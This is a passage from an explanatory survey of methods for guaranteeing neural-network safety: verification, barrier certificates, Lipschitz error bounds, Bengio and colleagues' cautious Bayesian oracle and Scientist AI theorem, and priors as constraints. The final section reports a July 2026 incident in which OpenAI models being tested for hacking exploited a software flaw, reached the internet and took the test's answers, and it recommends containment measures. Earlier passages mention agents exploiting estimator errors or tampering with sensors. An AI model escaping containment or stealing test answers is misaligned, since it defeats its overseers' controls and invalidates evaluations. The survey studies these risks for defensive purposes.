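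### Discarding networks that can disagree most

Verification can also help a developer choose between several trained networks. For two networks f₁ and f₂, the developer computes the largest difference |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| over the region. If this difference is D, at least one of the networks is wrong by D/2 or more at the input where it occurs, whatever the right answer is.

In 2023, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, turned this into a method of selection. It trains several networks that differ only in their seed, then works as follows:

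1. For each pair, a verifier answers whether the two outputs can ever differ by at least some amount. Repeating the question with larger or smaller amounts narrows down the largest possible difference.
2. Each network gets a score, which is its average largest difference from the others.
3. The method discards the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recomputes the scores of the rest, and repeats until the scores are similar.

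One way to screen trained networks is to remove those that disagree most with the others. This assumes that networks that handle new inputs well tend to behave alike, while the others fail in different ways. For example, three networks might have the form f(x) = x + a·max(0, x − 2), with a equal to 0, 0.1 and 10. Each network's score is the average of its largest differences from the other two on inputs between −2 and 3. The scores are 5.05, 5.0 and 9.95, so the network with a = 10 is removed first.

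Amir and colleagues trained 16 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. All of them did well on the short platform they trained on, but 11 did poorly when the cart started on a longer, shifted one. The method kept three of the 16, and all three did well. In another test, the agents controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and nine of 16 failed under heavy data loss. The method removed all nine and ended with the best agent. Gradient search, which Amir and colleagues also tried in place of the verifier, often underestimated the largest differences, and in most cases the method then kept agents that did badly.

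The selection is only a heuristic, because two networks can provably agree and both be wrong. If the three copies had a = 0, 10 and 10.1, the method would discard the first, which is the only correct one. Reward models that share errors would also pass this check.

### Losses that reach zero only for safe networks

Zero training loss normally guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training set. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a loss that reaches zero only if safety holds over a whole region, so the guarantee holds whichever zero-loss network training finds.

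Their method applies to systems that change step by step, such as the traffic on each stretch of a motorway. A network learns a "barrier certificate", a function B that gives each state of the system a number. It must satisfy three conditions, for constants γ < δ < η:

- B is at most γ in every starting state.
- B is at least η in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B is at most δ, it is still at most δ one step later.

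A system that starts with B at or below γ can then never reach an unsafe state, because B never rises above δ.

Finitely many checks can cover infinitely many states if both the system and B are monotone, meaning that raising any part of the input never lowers any part of the output. Over a box of states, B is then highest at the top corner, where every coordinate is at its maximum, and lowest at the bottom corner. The loss adds up the squared violations of the three conditions at these corners. If some state x in a box has B(x) at most δ, then B is also at most δ at the bottom corner, and the loss penalizes B for exceeding δ at the state the top corner moves to in one step. If B is at most δ there, it is at most δ wherever x moves, because x can't end up higher than the top corner does.

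For example, suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 that changes from x to 0.5x + 0.2 at each step. It starts between 0 and 0.4, and states of 0.8 or more are unsafe. Let B(x) = x, with γ = 0.4, δ = 0.6 and η = 0.8.

| Box | Value of B at the corner that matters | Top corner after one step | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 (start) | 0.4 at the top | 0.4 | Both at or below their limits |
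| 0.4 to 0.8 | Not needed | 0.6 | At most δ |
| 0.8 to 1 (unsafe) | 0.8 at the bottom | Not needed, since B is already above δ | At least η |

The loss is zero, and two steps of a simulator, from 0.4 and from 0.8, prove that the system stays safe forever.

If B were not monotone, it could have a narrow bump between the corners, so zero loss would guarantee nothing about its values there. A monotone network cannot have such a bump, because a bump rises and then falls. Alavi and colleagues make the network monotone by combining non-negative weights with maximum and minimum operations.

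The proof also requires that the boxes cover every possible state, that the simulator is accurate, and that the real system is monotone, which the developer must know in advance. For a safe monotone system, a monotone certificate exists if raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as with traffic that is already too dense. Training may still fail to find it, and a loss above zero doesn't show whether the system is safe. In a traffic example with just two road sections, the method failed with four boxes and succeeded only after the number was increased to 103,000.

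A version that looks several steps ahead can need far fewer boxes. Alavi and colleagues used it to certify a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes, with 13,666 simulator samples. Here training also produced a second network that controls the system, and the certificate covers the two together. Most classifiers have no such structure, since brightening a pixel can make a picture look either more or less like a cat.

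### Specifying the region and the harm

All these methods need an exact description of the allowed inputs and of the outputs that count as unsafe. This description is easy to write for ACAS Xu, a set of competition networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. An engineer can write down a range for each input and name the advice that would be wrong within those ranges.

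The set of inputs to check is much harder to define for text. In one of the competition's benchmarks, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier can prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But a rewording they didn't generate may lie outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

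Checking every possible text isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. It concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure a tool can exploit, such as the sentences that a simple grammar allows.

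For a chatbot, harm is also hard to define. Watanabe notes that verification can determine whether a stated property holds, but not which properties and regions matter. Watanabe therefore recommends enforcing precise rules, such as a ban on outgoing network connections, in the software around the model, so that they hold regardless of what the model outputs.

Another option is to describe the inputs by their statistics instead of a box. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers every probability distribution with a given mean and covariance, and bounds the average margin over the worst share ε of cases. If the margin were a linear function of the inputs, with mean m and standard deviation s, the bound would be

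m + s · √((1 − ε)/ε)

With m = −5 and s = 0.4, the worst 1% of cases average at most −1.0, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the worst 0.1%, the bound rises to 7.6, which no longer guarantees safety. This guarantee is stronger than a test on one distribution, but it still allows rare failures and holds only if the mean and covariance are correct.

### Computational hardness

Even with an exact specification, some networks are very hard to verify. The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, we have to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of clauses all hold, where each clause joins three variables or their opposites with "or". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", the neuron

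max(0, C − A − B)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives zero exactly when every clause holds.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs two more neurons for each variable:

max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1)

This is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 test networks of this general kind. The competition uses them because the correct answers are known in advance.

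A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Watanabe cites an earlier proof that ReLU verification is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in NP. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size.

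Some claims about how long verification takes also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Claims of exponential running time that relied on the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness result still holds, because it depends only on translations between problems, such as the one above, and a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. The refutation also does not affect results that count examples or queries, such as the theorem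 of Berner and colleagues and the count of token sequences.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and many practical ones are much easier. The competition's winner settled 94% of the main track's questions within the time limits.

### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The winning tool scored 2,344 points on 24 sets of problems worth at most 100 points each, so it must have earned points on every set, including the one for VGGNet16. But a tool earns the same points for finding a failure as for proving safety, so the score does not show whether the winner proved VGGNet16 safe in any of the 18 problems.

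The number of inputs matters as well as the number of parameters. Other networks in the competition had up to 68 million parameters but only two to five inputs, which makes splitting the input region far more practical.

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to attention, the step that combines information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and uses a function called softmax, so straight-line bounds fit it less well. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images used two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers kept shallow and narrow. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. The benchmark's questions allowed each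 pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

Verification software can also be wrong. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Rounding is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that when an output is very close to the limit, the same input can count as a failure on one system and not on another. A developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one that matters, with a gap larger than any rounding error.

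## Guarantees that cover every candidate network or the training process

Some guarantees, unlike a verifier's, don't require examining the finished network. Developers can bound the outputs of every network that fits the data and obeys a stated limit, or bound the probability that training produces a dangerous network. Both guarantees depend on assumptions that go beyond the training data.

### Limiting how steeply a network can change

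The simplest assumption is a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose every allowed function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and outputs 1 at a certain training input. At a distance of 3 from that input, the output can differ from 1 by at most 2 × 3 = 6, so every allowed function's output is between −5 and 7. This range doesn't depend on the seed, the optimiser or the number of parameters.

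More training examples can narrow the range. If another training input is at distance 1 and has an output of 2, the value must also lie between 0 and 4.

In the earlier network f(x) = x + a·max(0, x − 2), the slope beyond x = 2 is 1 + a, so a Lipschitz constant of 2 means a must lie between −3 and 1. The output at x = 3 then lies between 0 and 4, and the output at x = 100 lies between −194 and 198. The constant also limits the height of narrow bumps. If two training inputs are 0.2 apart and both have an output of zero, a bump between them can rise no higher than 0.2.

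In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) use spectral normalisation to build such a limit into part of a network. After each training step, the method computes the largest factor by which each weight matrix stretches any vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds the layer's limit. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the product of the layers' limits bounds the Lipschitz constant of these layers combined. For example, three layers with a limit of 1.25 each have a combined constant of at most 1.96.

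This bounds the network's output but not its error. Even if a network can't output more than 7, the right answer may be 50. A bound on the error also needs a limit on how steeply the right answer can change, and developers can only assume that limit.

### Error bounds that grow with distance

Ataei and colleagues consider all the functions that meet their assumptions and match the data within a tolerance. Any of these could be the true function, so the worst-case error at a new input is the largest gap there between the network and any function in the set. If the network and the true function both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, this gap is at most

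2Lr + ε

where r is the distance to the nearest training input and ε allows for noise in the data. With L = 2, r = 3 and no noise, the bound is 12, which is the gap between a network that rises to 7 and a true function that falls to −5. A verifier such as CROWN can't provide this bound, because it works from the network's weights and has no information about the true function.

To get tighter bounds, Ataei and colleagues use a network with two stages. The first passes each input coordinate through its own small ReLU network with a limited Lipschitz constant. The second consists of splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The knots come from training examples, so the network's error there is known. The method bounds the splines' error between knots, then adds the first stage's largest error multiplied by the second stage's Lipschitz constant. If the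 first stage's error is at most 0.3, the second stage's Lipschitz constant is 2, and the splines' error is at most 0.1, the total error is at most 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The table shows what happened on a simple test function, 10·cos(x), when they assumed too small a Lipschitz constant.

| Constant used, as a share of the estimated one | Average error bound | True values outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
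| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

The network's typical error was about 0.58 in every row, so its accuracy did not show that the bounds had become unreliable. Ataei and colleagues attribute the 1.5% in the first row to noise that they added to the data. Their theory assumes that noise has an upper limit, but the added noise followed a normal distribution, which has no such limit.

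In practice, developers have to estimate the constant from the training data, as Ataei and colleagues did. Without noise, the steepest slope between any two training points can't exceed the true constant but can be far below it. For example, the function could have a narrow, steep bump between training points that doesn't affect the slope between any pair of them. Developers therefore can't use the data to confirm the assumption that the guarantee needs.

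In another experiment, Ataei and colleagues left a gap in the training data. The training inputs lay between −7.5 and −3 or between 3 and 7.5. They tested five true functions, each with an added bump of height 10 centred on zero. Their bounds held at every test point in the gap. The bounds from SNGP and DUE, two probabilistic methods for neural networks, failed at 54% to 98% of those points.

The bounds that held were wide, with averages from 7 to 37 depending on the function. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that also becomes less certain away from the data, had no failures in four of the five cases, and its bounds in those four averaged between 0.6 and 2.5. A worst-case bound can therefore be much wider than it needs to be to cover the actual error.

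These bounds are also less useful for inputs with many coordinates, because the nearest training input is usually far away. If 1,000 coordinates vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a new input is typically about 12 away from the nearest of a million training inputs. A Lipschitz constant of 2 then allows the output to differ from the known answer for that training input by up to about 24. Ordinary photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they are closer together, but a safety claim may have to cover inputs that look nothing like ordinary photographs.

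### Acting on the most worrying plausible hypothesis

Ataei and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't directly apply to yes-or-no outputs, and many harms either happen or don't. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead use a list of theories about the world as the candidates. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory gave the data. Before an agent acts, each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm.

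| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 10.2%. If the limit is 20%, a rule based on the average allows the action, even though the chance of harm is 90% if theory C is true. A cautious rule rejects the action because it uses the highest prediction from any sufficiently plausible theory.

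A number α sets how plausible a theory must be. The rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Theory C qualifies with α = 0.05 but not with α = 0.2, which leaves 2% as the highest remaining prediction.

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the chance of failure a developer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under this rule, if α is below δp, the true theory stays on the list however long the agent runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory on the list is never lower than the true chance.

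The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. This quantity doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior always stays above δp. That is more than α times any combined probability, because no combined probability exceeds 1.

The true theory must be among the candidates. If its prior is small, the rule has to keep very implausible theories. For example, with a prior of one in a million and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.00000001.

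This rule can handle theories that no data can distinguish, unlike a rule that uses only the best-fitting theory. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts what a sensor records as harm. While the sensor works, both give the data the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. With a small enough α, the rule keeps both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the rule can reject an action that would tamper with it, even if no earlier action has.

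The paper also has a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source. After enough examples, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the result doesn't give the number of examples, and it requires every theory to make different predictions about the data, so it excludes theories that agree on everything the source can produce but disagree elsewhere.

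Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the lever's reward. The machine explodes if a reward, which includes random noise, exceeds a threshold. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005.

With α close to 0, explosions were rare, but the rule rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule did about as well as one based on the average prediction.

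Even a rule that used the true theory led to frequent explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. A game lasts up to 25 turns, and 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't by itself keep the total risk low.

For realistic systems, no one can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it, but that network could also make errors on inputs that its training data doesn't cover, and an agent might learn to exploit those errors.

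### The chance that training produces a dangerous network

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that training returns a dangerous network. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that answers questions with probabilities and, if the design works, has no goals of its own. Training moves the predictor towards the ideal posterior, the probabilities that follow exactly from a prior and a fixed dataset.

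A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a stated harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the predictor underestimates this increase, the guardrail can release an answer it should have withheld.

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the chance of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where an increase of 1 takes a 1% chance to about 2.7%. Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior, so a predictor doesn't count as dangerous if the data and the prior give no reason to expect the harm.

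The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of training loss. It uses two constants:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the parameters are random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell.

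To prove this, multiply the probability that training is in each band by the dangerous share of that band, and add up the results. Each share is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is at most R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the total is at most C_bad × R_shell. Here is an invented example with C_bad = 10:

| Loss band | Chance that training is in it | Dangerous share before training | Largest share after training |
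|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Middle | 30% | 4 in a million | 40 in a million |
| Low | 60% | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |

The total probability is at most 25 in a million, and the theorem's simpler bound is 10 × 4 = 40 in a million.

The same proof would work for any property of a network, such as a tendency to answer in French. Only the two constants are specific to safety. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but the bound is useless unless the product of the two constants is small. Suppose that in each band, one predictor in 10²⁰ is dangerous before training, and that training raises this fraction to half in one band. C_bad is then at least 5 × 10¹⁹, and the bound is at least 50%.

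Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only minimum is the ideal posterior. A predictor trained to exactly zero loss would therefore give the ideal answer to every question it covers, and the theorem would be unnecessary. Zero loss on an ordinary training objective doesn't guarantee ideal answers.

Even then, the guardrail might allow many small risks that add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects add, an initial 1% chance of harm rises to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the ideal posterior is safe over a whole deployment.

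### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns with each user. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

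They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the numbers are only illustrative. But the result is tiny only because the example treats the errors as independent. Suppose instead that one predictor in 1,000 has a single flaw that makes it miss slow, friendly manipulation in every conversation, while the other predictors make each error independently about 0.9% of the time. Any one error still occurs in 1% of predictors, but about one predictor in 1,000 now makes all 10,000 errors.

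Errors in a neural network often share a cause because the same parameters produce all its answers. One of the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained scored 0% on pairs of sentences with swapped roles, because a single tendency can make the answer to every such pair wrong. The five reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined could all overrate lists.

Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric version of the argument. They treat a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question, where the loss fixes the arrow's length. The predictor is dangerous only if the arrow points far enough into the few dimensions that matter for the harm. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 dimensions matter, and a predictor is dangerous if those dimensions hold at least 5% of the arrow's squared length. If every direction is equally likely, they hold 1% on average, and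 the paper's formula puts the chance of reaching 5% below 10⁻⁸⁹.

If the parameters are shared, though, some directions are more likely than others. The errors might vary along only 200 independent directions, 10 of which matter for the harm. Those 10 account for 5% of the squared length on average, and the chance that they account for at least 5% is about 44%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors line up with directions in which the loss is flat and the volume is large.

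The studies that measured the rarity of bad solutions counted networks with low average accuracy, so they don't settle the question. The earlier linear model with 100 irrelevant inputs shows that large errors off the support can be typical of random solutions even when the fit is perfect.

### What the training signal contains

Bengio and colleagues give two replies to the worry that training might favour dangerous predictors. The first is that nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, because the dataset is fixed and developers must not choose between predictors based on what happened, or what they expect to happen, after deployment. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this rule if it rewards a model for its effects on people.

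In their formal version of this rule, swapping two futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior must not change how training treats a predictor. In one of their examples, a number z moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects the direction. A predictor that also treats the swapped futures alike must give "up" at z = 1 the same probability as "down" at z = −1. It therefore can't steer z towards 5 from both 1 and −1, because that would mean favouring "up" at both. It can still steer z towards 0, because that means favouring "down" at 1 and "up" at −1.

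Training under this rule doesn't directly select for dangerous predictors, which supports a small C_bad. But it can still favour a property that the loss doesn't reward. In the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, every network that gradient flow could reach is fragile, even though nothing in the loss rewards fragility. This doesn't show that C_bad is large, because fragile networks may also be common among random networks with the same loss. It does show that a property isn't necessarily rare just because the loss doesn't reward it. The reply also doesn't affect R_shell, which describes random predictors before any training.

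The second reply is that training includes safety questions. The objective must give these questions a minimum weight, so that a predictor that consistently underestimates harm has a higher loss. Suppose safety questions carry 10% of the weight and a flaw adds 2 to the average loss on them. The total loss rises by 0.2, which is enough for training to correct the flaw. If the flaw adds 2 to the loss on only one safety question in a million, the total rises by 0.0000002.

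This reply is stronger because it explains why training might remove a broad shared flaw. However, R_shell is the maximum over all bands, so moving flawed predictors to a band with higher loss doesn't lower it, and may increase the dangerous share of that band. A more detailed theorem in the paper's appendix weights each band by the probability that training is in it, so it can account for training leaving the worst bands.

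Both replies concern harms that require coordinated or very large errors, so the rarity argument doesn't apply when one ordinary mistake can cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues also leave out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes due to missing data.

### Testing the two constants

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to disprove the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many predictors, by random initialisation and by separate training runs, and group them into narrow bands of loss. They would then search each band for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training spends most of its time. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that they are rare.

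Finding no dangerous predictors among a few thousand random ones would be much weaker evidence, because the dangerous share could still be far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Random initialisation also almost never produces a predictor with low loss, so the low-loss bands, which matter most, are the hardest to sample. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that sample by energy level, which could help. The Wang–Landau studies described earlier used such a method, but on much smaller networks.

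For C_bad, they propose checking whether any quantity available to the optimiser, such as gradient size or loss curvature, predicts which predictors are dangerous among those with similar loss. A strong link would mean that training could concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident. Both tests need a practical substitute for the definition of "dangerous", which depends on the ideal posterior, and no one can compute that.

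### Priors as safety constraints

Watanabe argues that using a Bayesian prior to give unsafe networks a low probability moves the problem without making it easier, although this seems like a more direct solution.

Part of the argument concerns how much influence a prior keeps as data accumulate. In singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning when many parameter settings fit equally well, a region of parameter space gets more posterior probability if it has a lower value of approximately

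n · (loss) + λ · ln n

Here n is the number of examples, and λ measures how quickly the volume of good fits in the region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A smooth prior that is positive everywhere doesn't change λ. If the prior makes a region 1,000 times less likely, it adds 6.9 to this value, however large n is. A difference of 1 in λ adds 13.8 at a million examples and more as n grows, so the difference in λ eventually outweighs the prior.

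A prior that falls to zero on the unwanted settings has a lasting effect. Suppose a model with a single parameter w fits best at w = 0, and we replace a prior that is flat near that point with one proportional to w². This raises λ from 1/2 to 3/2. With a million examples, the posterior probability of the region around w = 0 falls by a factor of about a million relative to other regions.

To build such a prior, a developer has to know which settings to exclude. In the network x + a·max(0, x − 2), for example, a prior that excludes values of a above 1 keeps the output at x = 3 at or below 4. To choose that cut-off, the developer must first decide that outputs above 4 are unsafe and work out which values of a produce them. Watanabe argues more generally that if safe and unsafe networks make identical predictions on the data, any prior that separates them must already contain the definition of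 "unsafe".

Nobody can list the weight settings that would lead a language model to break out of a test environment. A tiny change in the weights can also switch such behaviour on or off, so the unsafe settings need not form a simple region. Watanabe accepts that priors work for constraints with a simple form in the weights, such as symmetry or monotonicity. Developers can also constrain the weights with a Lipschitz limit, which doesn't require a list of harmful outputs.

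The two proposals by Bengio and colleagues still need information about harm, even though they don't try to exclude unsafe networks through the prior. The 2024 paper requires some process that produces data about harm. In the 2026 paper, developers describe the harm in words, and the predictor has to interpret that description. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

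A penalty during training cannot enforce an exact limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If breaking a rule earns 10 points and the penalty is 5, training favours breaking it. Raising the penalty without limit would magnify any mistakes in detecting violations. Watanabe therefore relies on training only to make bad behaviour less likely, and on the software around the model to enforce exact limits.

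An incident in July 2026 shows that those limits also need care, because they can depend on software with bugs. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, without the safety filters it uses in its products. According to Watanabe, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages, reached the internet, and took the test's answers from a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

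Watanabe recommends supplying every package in advance so the model needs no connection, keeping the answers where the model can't access them, and having a shutdown switch that works without the model's cooperation. These measures limit which systems a model can reach, but they can't stop a chatbot from giving a user harmful advice, because a chatbot is useful only if its text reaches the user.
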